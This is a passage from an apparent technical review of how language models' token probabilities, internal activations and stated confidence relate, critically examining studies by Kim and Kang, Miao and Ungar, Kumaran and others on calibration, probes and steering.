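Token confidence also depends on the prompt, and Kim and Kang measured how much this affects comparisons between token confidence and stated confidence. Five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets in free text, which made 20 combinations of model and dataset. The prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong, and recomputed only the token confidence. They did this with the answer placed directly after a bare question, after the question and the word "Answer:", and in its original position after the full prompt and the word "Guess:".

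| Context | Average token confidence | AUROC of token confidence | AUROC of verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| Question and "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| Original prompt and "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Verbalized confidence predicts which answers are right much better than token confidence after a bare question, but token confidence is better in the original context. By AUROC, the better channel changed between these two contexts in 13 of the 20 combinations, or in 8 if we count only those where the 95% intervals supported the ranking in both contexts. By ECE, it also changed in 8. The effect of context was at least as large in four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. In base models it was smaller and had no consistent direction.

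Most of the increase in AUROC came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Kim and Kang changed the context one piece at a time, starting from the question and "Answer:". Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised AUROC by 0.062, the instruction raised it by 0.109, and the rest of the output format raised it by 0.040, while the request for a probability lowered it by 0.002. These amounts depend on the order of the changes, but the instruction made the largest difference in both orders the paper reports. The instruction probably helped because, without it, a chat model tends to begin with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right.

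Zhang and colleagues also found that asking a model for its confidence barely changes its token confidence. When they removed the request, average token confidence for instruction-tuned models went from 0.875 to 0.881, a difference that could easily be chance. For base models it rose by 0.02 to 0.05, a small but significant increase.

No prompt gives a neutral measure of token confidence. Kim and Kang had the same models answer under another prompt, which asked only for a guess, and the answer changed on about 60% of the questions. On those questions, each answer tended to have higher token confidence under the prompt that produced it. The original answer scored 0.318 above the new one under the original prompt and 0.121 below it under the guess prompt. If the score will decide whether to show an answer to a user, Kim and Kang recommend measuring it under the prompt that produced that answer.

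Kim and Kang also require that the token score and the label both belong to the answer the model gave. When they deliberately broke this rule by computing the probability of the dataset's reference answer instead, average token confidence in the original context fell from 0.732 to 0.273, but AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer is usually improbable when the model has given a different one, so its probability partly reflects whether the two answers match. This makes token confidence look better without measuring confidence in the answer the user receives. In a correlation study, the same mistake would pair the token score of one answer with the stated confidence in another.

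When a second prompt asks the model for its confidence in an answer, the answer's exact wording affects the confidence it states. On TriviaQA, stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the reference form of an answer than for the first alternative name on the dataset's list, although both were correct.

Kim and Kang compare how well each score predicts correctness, but they don't report the correlation between the scores. The rise in AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757 therefore doesn't show that the two scores agreed more. It does show that the order of the token scores changed while the stated scores stayed the same, which would normally change the correlation between them. To estimate the size of that change, suppose that half the answers are right, and that the two scores are unrelated among right answers and among wrong ones. The correlation between the scores is then the product of their correlations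 with correctness. Converting the AUROC values with the earlier formula gives 0.12 × 0.35, or about 0.04, after a bare question and 0.45 × 0.35, or about 0.16, in the original context. The real values could differ a lot, since the scores may also be related among right answers or among wrong ones.

A correlation study should therefore print the whole prompt and mark where the scored answer begins. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 comparisons of verbalized confidence with probability-based scores, from 12 studies, and found that four did not state the context of the probability score. By their reading, nine of the 15 probability scores came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six from one that did.

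This mismatch doesn't explain the low correlations in Zhang and colleagues' classification tasks or in Ni and colleagues' study, where both scores came from the same reply. Context also matters less when a model chooses from listed options. In Kim and Kang's multiple-choice test, changing the context shifted the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never changed which channel was better. Mismatched contexts are a bigger concern in free-text studies that score an answer after a prompt other than the one that produced it.

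### How much of the weakness measurement explains

A generous calculation corrects 0.135 for random error, giving 0.17, and then triples the spread of the stated scores, giving 0.46. Even then, the two scores would share only about a fifth of their variance. The two corrections probably also overlap, because crowding makes a score less reliable. With the better-supported figures (near-perfect agreement on exact repeats, a small loss from rounding and the modest slope in Zhang and colleagues' regression), the result is closer to 0.2. Measurement probably explains some of the weakness, but better measurement is unlikely to reveal a strong agreement between token confidence and the number a model writes.

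The measurement view is more convincing about single results. Zhang and colleagues showed in their prompt tests how much wording can change a correlation, so a published coefficient depends on the prompt as well as the model. Processing the scores can also inflate the coefficient. Ghosh and colleagues found a pooled correlation of 0.086 between stated confidence and a probe of the model's activations. After they recalibrated each score separately for every combination of model and task, the correlation was 0.83, mostly because some combinations were much harder than others.

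The largest uncertainty is how much the format of the question contributes to the weak correlation. Researchers could test this by asking for confidence in several formats and correlating the average with token confidence. Suppose each format correlates at 0.135 with token confidence, and the formats correlate at 0.10 with one another, the average of the three values that Ghosh and colleagues report. The average of three formats would then correlate at about 0.21 with token confidence, and the average of ten at about 0.31. If the correlation stayed near 0.135 as researchers added formats, differences between formats would not explain why it is low.

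## The view that the model fails to say what it internally represents

Measurement problems probably account for only a small part of the weak correlation. One possible explanation for the rest is that the model has usable information about how likely its answer is to be right, but doesn't use it when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, call the poor calibration of stated confidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

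Some results fit this view well. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested the small model Qwen2-VL-2B on degraded images. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even when low light cut its accuracy to 0.22. An internal confidence score for the same predictions detected errors with AUROC values from 0.82 to 0.99.

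Probes give similar results on text. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe only on TriviaQA and tested it on other question sets. On EntityQ, the probe's ECE hardly changed, while that of stated confidence more than doubled. The probe did worse on harder sets but still beat stated confidence on every measure. The advantage can be modest. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites AUROC values of 0.6 to 0.8 for probes on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

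### Separate probes for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar studied how a model's internal information about accuracy relates to the confidence it states. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked only for a rating from 0 to 100 of how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, and a third asked for both.

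The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share that were correct as the model's accuracy on that question. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer), to predict this accuracy. The probe used activations from the end of the answer-only prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could estimate the model's chance of solving the problem but not whether a particular answer was right.

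For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy grouped into bins. Binning can inflate a correlation, but it probably didn't inflate this one by much, because at its best layer the probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy on held-out questions, which requires a correlation of at least 0.74.

A second probe predicted the number that the model wrote under the confidence-only prompt, and explained up to 85% of the variance in that number. Miao and Ungar compared the two probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, and they concluded that the model represents its likely accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

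### Rating and answering in one reply

The researchers used a different method to compare the confidence-only and joint prompts. They subtracted the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, did the same for low- and high-accuracy cases, and took the cosine between the two differences. The cosine rose to +0.26 at layer 21 under the confidence-only prompt. Under the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

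Miao and Ungar call this the "Reasoning Contamination Effect". They suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem registers as engagement rather than difficulty, which inflates confidence on the problems that are hardest for the model.

The published prompt makes this explanation doubtful. It tells the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and the paper reports using activations from the end of the prompt throughout. The model hadn't written any reasoning by then, so reasoning can't have contaminated the activations. The activations might instead differ because the model is about to write different text. The confidence-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the rating comes next, whereas the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer.

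Cacioli's study of saturated confidence scores included a partial check of this effect in one model that writes out its reasoning. Longer reasoning correlated with lower stated confidence (−0.41, or −0.36 after allowing for question difficulty). Cacioli considers this consistent with both reasoning contamination and a simpler account, in which hard questions take more tokens and receive lower ratings. The negative correlation favours the simpler account, because longer reasoning should go with higher ratings if effort inflated confidence.

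### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar next tested whether they could change stated confidence by changing the activations. They gave the model each problem with 11 versions of the confidence-only prompt, most with an added note such as an instruction to be very cautious. For each problem, they subtracted the average activations for ratings below 25 from those for ratings above 75. They averaged these differences over all problems to get a steering vector, which they added to the activations in varying amounts while the model wrote its rating.

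Llama's average rating on the mathematics problems was 45 without steering. Subtracting 0.75 times the vector lowered it to 18, and adding the same amount raised it to 86. A vector from the mathematics problems also shifted ratings on the other datasets, although Qwen's ratings moved much less. Vectors from the base models shifted the ratings of instruction-tuned models too.

High and low ratings of the same problem come from prompts with different notes. Comparing them therefore controls for the problem but not for prompt wording, although the paper says it controls for wording. The vector may largely represent an instruction to sound cautious or confident as a result.

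To improve calibration, the researchers used the accuracy probe's estimate as the target rating for each question. They tried a range of steering strengths on validation questions and recorded the average rating each produced. For each new question, they then used the strength that should produce its target. The results below are for the mathematics problems and are given as percentages. The Brier score here is the average squared gap between a question's confidence score and the model's accuracy on it. The last column is a rough estimate, not a result from the paper.

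| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Brier, unsteered | Brier, steered | Brier, token score shifted by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The paper reports a four- to sevenfold drop in ECE, but its own figures give a 3.4- to 10.6-fold drop. The gain is large either way, and it shows that a probe can predict accuracy and that steering can control the number the model writes. The result doesn't show that the model could have used the information by itself, because the probe's estimate determined how strongly the researchers steered each rating. A developer could display that estimate directly, but the paper doesn't report how well this would have worked.

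The last column gives another reason for caution. Token probability did far worse than stated confidence in this test, with an ECE of 68 to 75, but nearly all of that error seems to be a constant offset. Llama's token score differed from its accuracy by 0.685 on average, with a Brier score of 0.505. If the gap was always in the same direction, shifting every score by 0.685 would leave a Brier score of $0.505-0.685^2$, or about 0.036. The steered ratings are somewhat better than this crude correction for Llama and Mistral, and worse for Qwen. Much of the improvement over unsteered confidence could therefore come from correcting its average level, which requires no information about individual questions.

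### What the angle between two probes means

The claim that accuracy and stated confidence are separate rests mainly on the cosine below 0.04. But perpendicular weights don't make the outputs of two probes uncorrelated. If the activations $h$ have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the correlation between probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

$$\text{corr}(w_A\cdot h,\;w_B\cdot h)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

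The ordinary cosine leaves out the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations. In general, it equals the correlation between two probes' outputs only if all activations vary by the same amount and independently of one another. For example, if three activations are independent, the first may have a standard deviation of 1 and the others 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) then have a cosine of 0.01, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.99 because the activations they weight differently hardly vary.

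In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on network activations to tell true statements from false ones in several domains. The formula above, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one domain worked in another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 directions, so differences between two probes along the other directions could hide a real similarity when measured by the ordinary cosine.

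Two random vectors would also probably have a cosine near zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, and about 95% of random pairs of vectors with that many entries have cosines within 0.03 of zero. Other papers nevertheless treat such values as evidence of separate representations. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.007 between a probe for the model's verdict on an answer and one for how reliably it can retrieve the information, and calls the directions "geometrically independent".

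Neuroscientists met a related problem when they used linear models to interpret brain recordings, and the usual reference is *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014). Suppose one activation contains a signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), although the second contains no signal. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix shows where the signal is, a correction given as $a=\Sigma w$ in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*. With equal amounts of signal and noise, this gives (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second activation.

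*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied the correction to 150 language-model probes. The corrected vectors nearly matched the difference between the two classes' average activations, with a median cosine of 0.99, while the raw weights had cosines of only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), the weights of six probes were nearly perpendicular to one another on average, even though a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variance in the corresponding mean differences.

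Mean differences are therefore a better guide to where a model represents something, and Miao and Ungar used them to find a cosine of +0.26 for the confidence-only prompt, a partial alignment. But mean differences can exaggerate a weak relationship. Suppose the activations vary mostly with problem length, and length correlates at −0.1 with accuracy and +0.1 with stated confidence. The two mean differences would point in almost opposite directions, yet length would contribute only −0.01 to the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A cosine of −0.63 could arise this way.

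Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection and tested whole sets of directions. Some of these tests compare only angles, so they have the same weakness, but others take the covariance into account. The strongest correlation between any combination of five accuracy directions and any combination of five confidence directions was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and reached 0.40 at its highest. After they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, a confidence probe still explained 96% to 99% as much variance as before. After they removed ten confidence directions, an accuracy probe still explained 72% to 96% as much. This is better evidence than the cosine, and it supports a weak link between accuracy and stated confidence. It doesn't support the paper's description of the shared structure as negligible, since the accuracy probe lost more than a quarter of its explained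 variance in some layers.

Even a careful comparison of the probes may add little to what the model's behaviour shows. A probe that explains 85% of the variance in stated confidence produces almost the same scores as the model, so its output must correlate with accuracy about as well as stated confidence does. A more direct test would be to correlate the ratings with accuracy across questions, but the paper doesn't report this.

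### Information the model may not use

A probe can also find information that the model does not use. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Across five model variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence took only two values, which had similar error rates.

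Goel and colleagues call this pattern "knowing but not saying". But if the activations indicate an error without indicating whether the model will recover from it, even an accurate report of this signal would be a poor estimate of the model's chance of being right.

Changing the activations is a stronger test of whether a model uses them. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along domain-specific truth directions, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the direction that worked across all domains made performance slightly worse. They conclude that a model may encode this general direction without using it to produce true answers.

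### Uncertainty in tone

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied how doubtful an answer sounds rather than the confidence number a model writes. Another language model scored the doubt expressed in each sampled answer, and the researchers compared the average score for a question with its semantic entropy. Both scores are high when uncertainty is high, so a faithful model would show a strong positive correlation:

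| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Some of the lowest values probably reflect a flaw in the measure. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain but has low semantic entropy, because its replies all mean the same thing. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions and Qwen 37%, and these two models had the lowest correlations. Ji and colleagues acknowledge the problem and don't count consistent refusals as failures.

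They also found a direction for expressed doubt by subtracting the average activation for confident-sounding cases from the average for doubtful-sounding ones. The directions from the three datasets were similar in the middle and later layers. Adding the direction made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain.

When the researchers then detected a likely false answer, they added the doubt direction in proportion to the gap between semantic entropy and expressed doubt. For Llama-3.1-8B, confident false answers fell from 32% to 22% of responses on average, while refusals rose from 19% to 28% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. As a control, the researchers added random vectors instead. On NQ-Open, these reduced confident false answers from 40% to 35%, compared with 26% for the doubt direction. On TriviaQA, random vectors produced most of the improvement,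 reducing confident false answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the doubt direction.

The two kinds of uncertainty contain different information. A classifier that used both detected false answers better than classifiers that used only one in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, although some gains were under one point of AUROC.

### Hedging phrases

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave an early definition of faithful hedging. If a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, its reply should sound unsure. They measured the gap between the model's confidence in a claim and how decisively it states the claim, which penalizes both too much hedging and too little. The models they tested did poorly on this measure.

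A model could still use hedges consistently in its own way. It might write "perhaps" whenever it is fairly confident, which would mislead readers who took the word in its usual sense but inform anyone who knew the pattern. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it. They measured confidence in a sentence as the share of newly sampled responses that did not contradict it.

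A phrase's average confidence predicted the confidence of new sentences that used it, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the Spearman correlation between the orders of the phrases on different datasets averaged 0.88 when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.27. The model could distinguish hedging from not hedging, but its order of hedges changed from one dataset to another.

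The averages for different phrases were also close together. The standard deviation across phrases was between 8% and 29% of the mean (the text gives a minimum of 17%, but three models in the table are lower). Liu and Cohan say that a lack of variation in the models' confidence can't explain this similarity, because confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. That range is weak evidence, since a few sentences near 0 would produce it even if almost all the others were near 1. The phrases were closest together in some of the strongest models, perhaps because those models gave consistent answers most of the time.

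### What would count against the view

The view would be hard to defend if hidden activations contained little information beyond what the question and answer already reveal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared activations with answer length, token confidence and question difficulty. Across questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little after accounting for difficulty, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the *same* question, which difficulty can't explain. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* used a stricter baseline that combined stated confidence, token probability, the model's verdict on its answer and a sampling score. Adding a probe raised the AUROC for correctness from 0.915 to 0.934. These results suggest that activations contain extra information, but perhaps not much.

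Researchers could test whether stated confidence draws on this information by strengthening or removing the accuracy signal in the activations and seeing what the model then writes. Miao and Ungar removed accuracy directions and retrained their probes, but they didn't report running the model without those directions. If stated confidence rose and fell with the signal, the model would be using the signal to state its confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives some reason to expect otherwise, since the components that write stated confidence depended on the chosen answer but hardly on whether it was correct. If neither the stated confidence nor the model's answers and refusals changed, the probe would have found information that the model doesn't use, and it would be misleading to say that the model fails to report it. The view would have the most support if answers or refusals changed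 while stated confidence stayed the same.

Stated confidence could also help predict correct answers even after controlling for the best available probe. It would then contain information the probe missed, so a failure to report the probe's signal would not fully explain stated confidence.

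## The view that stated confidence is a separate judgement

A model may state its confidence by judging its answer after producing it, rather than by reporting a hidden score. The stated confidence and the hidden score could then correlate weakly because they come from different computations, and it would be wrong to call this a failure to report the score.

### First-order and second-order confidence

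Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, borrow two terms from decision neuroscience. First-order confidence comes from the same signal that produced the decision. For example, someone judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right builds up evidence for one side, and the strength of that evidence determines both their choice and how sure they feel. Second-order confidence comes from evaluating the decision afterwards, which can draw on other information. In a language model, first-order confidence would be a reading of the token probabilities that selected the answer, and second-order confidence would be an assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

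The difference affects whether a model can notice its own mistakes. If a model picks the more probable of two options, that option has at least half of their combined probability. A first-order score therefore never falls below 0.5, so the model could never use it to conclude that it had probably chosen the wrong option. With a second-order judgement, the model could reach that conclusion. The judgement could also be biased towards the chosen option. People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, and researchers have found a similar tendency in language models.

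A weak correlation between token and verbalized confidence fits the second-order account, but it would also fit a model whose ratings were mostly habit. Telling these apart requires examining how the model produces the rating.

### How Gemma 3 produces a rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model with public weights. They first had Gemma answer trivia questions. Then, in a new prompt, they showed it each question with the answer it had given, followed by instructions to rate that answer on a ten-phrase scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

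The experiments rely on the fact that a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Activations at the line break right after the answer therefore can't reflect the rating instructions, which come later. If Gemma evaluates the answer only when it processes those instructions, the line break should hold no confidence score for researchers to change. If Gemma evaluates the answer as soon as the answer ends, the line break could store the result until Gemma generates the rating.

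The researchers tested this in four main ways:

- **Steering.** They took the average activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference couldn't simply be between right and wrong. Adding this vector at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, where Gemma writes the rating, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token after the line break did nothing.
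- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's input vectors with averages from other answers, which dropped ratings to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the next token recovered none.
- **Swapping.** They gave a highly rated answer the line-break activations of a poorly rated one. The rating fell, although the displayed question and answer hadn't changed, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings served as a control for the disturbance.
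- **Attention blocking.** Attention is the mechanism that lets a token draw information from earlier ones. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the link from the line break to the final colon changed about 21% of ratings. Cutting the colon's links to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control.

These results suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break, then to the rating. This route is clearest with the short prompt. With the ten-phrase prompt, cutting the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, but cutting the links from the line break to all later tokens changed 20% of ratings. The researchers think the information reaches the colon through the long instructions in between. They call retrieval from the line break the dominant route, but not the only one. Its dominance is hard to establish from a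 patch that recovers a quarter of the confidence, although we wouldn't expect restoring one position in one layer to recover all of it.

The main results held with a numerical scale, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping activations at the line break worked, but overwriting the activations there with an average made no difference. This is probably because the written reasoning, which is also in the prompt, contains much of the same information.

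The paper also concludes that models evaluate their answers automatically while generating them, but the experiments don't quite show this. Gemma was reading an answer back, in a prompt that began by describing a question "together with an answer you previously provided". The researchers argue that this produces the same activations at the line break as writing the answer would. The activations would be the same only if all the earlier text were identical, but the original prompt began with the confidence instructions. The safer conclusion is that Gemma evaluates an answer as it reads it, before it reaches the request for a rating.

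### What token probabilities leave unexplained

Kumaran and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from six measures of the answer's log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance across its tokens, and the values for the first and last token. Together, the six explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.32. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

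Inconsistent ratings account for only a little of this weakness. Gemma had also rated its answers in the original prompt, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. If 0.63 is the reliability of the ratings, correcting for it raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.40, or 16% of the variance. Asking for the rating afterwards, which Zhang and colleagues suggested might change their low correlations, also made little difference. The mean log-probability correlated at 0.23 with ratings given in the same reply as the answer, and at 0.29 with ratings given in response to the second prompt.

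The colon just before the answer provides another test, because its final activations produce the probabilities for the answer's first token. A first-order rating should therefore depend on the activations there, but steering, patching and averaging them had no effect on the rating. A probe at the colon predicted about 20% of the variance in ratings, compared with about 75% at the line break in the same analysis.

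This is good evidence that the rating reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the rating reflects more than first-order confidence in general, because all six measures describe a single wording of the answer. Gemma's probability for the *claim*, added up over every way of phrasing it, might have explained more, and the study didn't test semantic entropy or agreement between samples.

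The researchers say the extra 38% reflects a "richer evaluation" of the answer. But a probe that predicts ratings will also pick up any tendency that affects them, such as rating short answers highly. Whatever else went into them, Gemma's ratings were a slightly worse guide to correctness than the mean log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

### Rating an answer and committing to it

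If the rating is a separate judgement, it may be about something other than whether the answer is true. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the rating mostly reflects the model's commitment to its answer.

In the first stage of the test, a model answers a multiple-choice question and then rates its answer in a separate prompt. In the second stage, the model sees the question and answer again, without the rating, and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The prompt for this stage includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option. The design adapts experiments in which a rat chooses between two ports and then either waits for a reward or gives up.

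The test covered Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, all answering without written reasoning. The questions came from a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and from MMLU-Pro, which is harder and has ten options. Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83% across the eight combinations of model and question set. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen option, adjusted using separate questions to improve calibration.

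The study adds eight correlations to those already published. The Spearman correlations between token confidence and ratings on the ten-phrase scale ranged from 0.17 to 0.39, with an average of 0.29. The correlations with ratings from 0 to 100 had almost the same average, 0.28, but a wider range, from −0.11 to 0.51.

Kumaran measures how well each score predicts two outcomes, whether the answer is right and whether the model later abstains. For abstention, AUROC is the probability that an answer the model commits to has a higher score than one it withholds. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

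$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For the phrase ratings, the gap was positive in all eight combinations, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26. For token confidence, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was usually close to zero. The clearest case was Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, where the ratings predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 but barely predicted correctness, at 0.53. The gap remained when Kumaran removed the warning from the abstention prompt.

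### Two accounts of the gap

A positive gap doesn't show that ratings contain anything besides evidence about correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below some threshold, the rating would predict abstention perfectly, however well or badly it predicted the truth. Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of a rating $V$. In both, $z_T$ is the model's evidence that the answer is right, and the model abstains when $V$ is below a threshold:

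$$\text{Account 1: } V=z_T+\text{noise}\qquad\qquad \text{Account 2: } V=z_T+z_D$$

Here $z_D$ is a tendency to commit that has nothing to do with correctness. To separate the accounts, Kumaran uses token confidence as a stand-in for $z_T$, removes the part of the rating that a straight line can predict from it, and tests the residual. The same procedure in reverse gives a residual for token confidence. The table gives the median AUROC over the eight combinations, using the phrase ratings:

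| Score | Correctness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Token confidence | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Residual of verbalized confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Residual of token confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Kumaran concludes that the rating contains a component related to commitment but not to truth, as in Account 2. The two residuals differ most clearly in the correctness column. They predict abstention about equally well, and the small difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Token confidence and the rating therefore each contain information about the later decision that the other lacks.

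The published reasoning has a gap of its own. Kumaran writes that under Account 1 the residual should predict neither outcome, because it is only noise. But if the model abstains by applying a threshold to $V$, the noise helps to decide which ratings fall below it. With normally distributed scores and a threshold at the median, noise that correlates at $\rho$ with the rating predicts abstention with an AUROC of

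$$\frac12+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt2}$$

If the noise and the evidence have equal variance, $\rho$ is 0.71 and the AUROC is 0.83. As written, the two accounts have the same mathematical form, since both add a term unrelated to correctness and apply a threshold to the sum.

The experiment is better than this argument for it. The abstention prompt doesn't include the rating, so a random error in writing the rating can't influence the later decision. These models also used greedy decoding, which leaves little randomness in either reply. The residual must reflect something systematic that affects both the rating and the decision.

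### Ties in the ratings

A separate problem is that many answers share the same rating. If $V$ is the rating and $T$ is token confidence, the residual is $V-\alpha-\beta T$. Among answers with the same rating, only $T$ varies, so if $\beta$ is positive, ranking them by the residual reverses their order by token confidence.

In one extreme case, 98.6% of Gemma 4's usable numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100. Its token confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 for correctness and 0.82 for abstention. The residual of its rating had AUROCs of 0.215 and 0.177, close to one minus those values, so the residual was little more than token confidence with the ranking reversed.

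Kumaran treats that case as degenerate, but ties have a milder version of the same effect elsewhere. Let $q$ be the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers have the same rating, and let $A$ be the AUROC of token confidence within those pairs. If $\beta$ is too small to reverse the order of any two different ratings,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{residual}}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}}-q\,\big(A-\tfrac12\big)$$

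If the raw AUROC is 0.60, 60% of pairs are tied and $A$ is 0.70, the residual has an AUROC of 0.48. This can happen even if the rating contains entirely new evidence about correctness, with no relation to token confidence among right answers or among wrong ones. A fall from 0.60 to 0.49 therefore doesn't show that ratings add nothing. In half of the combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5. Kumaran interprets this as an "active reversal" of the link with truth, but ties could also produce it.

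Kumaran also ran a regression that uses the scores together, which avoids the problem. In predicting correctness, token confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the scores jointly explained. Each type of rating added a median of about 2%, and the phrase ratings added 13% at most. These figures understate the total contribution of ratings because they leave out what the two types of rating share only with each other. Still, they support the claim that ratings contained little extra evidence about correctness. For abstention, ties normally lower the residual's AUROC too, so the value of 0.64 probably understates the link between ratings and later decisions.

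### Two judgements on the same displayed answer

The rating prompt and the abstention prompt open with almost the same words, and both display the model's answer. Token confidence comes from the earlier prompt, in which the model chose an option. Ratings and abstention decisions might agree partly because both prompts ask the model to review a displayed answer. For example, a model biased towards answers containing technical terms would rate those answers highly and then commit to them.

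The earlier experiments don't settle this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which Kumaran's test builds on, also shows the model its answer when asking for a rating. When Ghosh and colleagues let models pass instead of answering, whether they passed had almost no relation to their stated confidence. Those were different models, and their ratings were heavily saturated, so the comparison is loose. But the result raises the possibility that ratings predict a decision mainly when the model makes it by reviewing an answer it has been shown.

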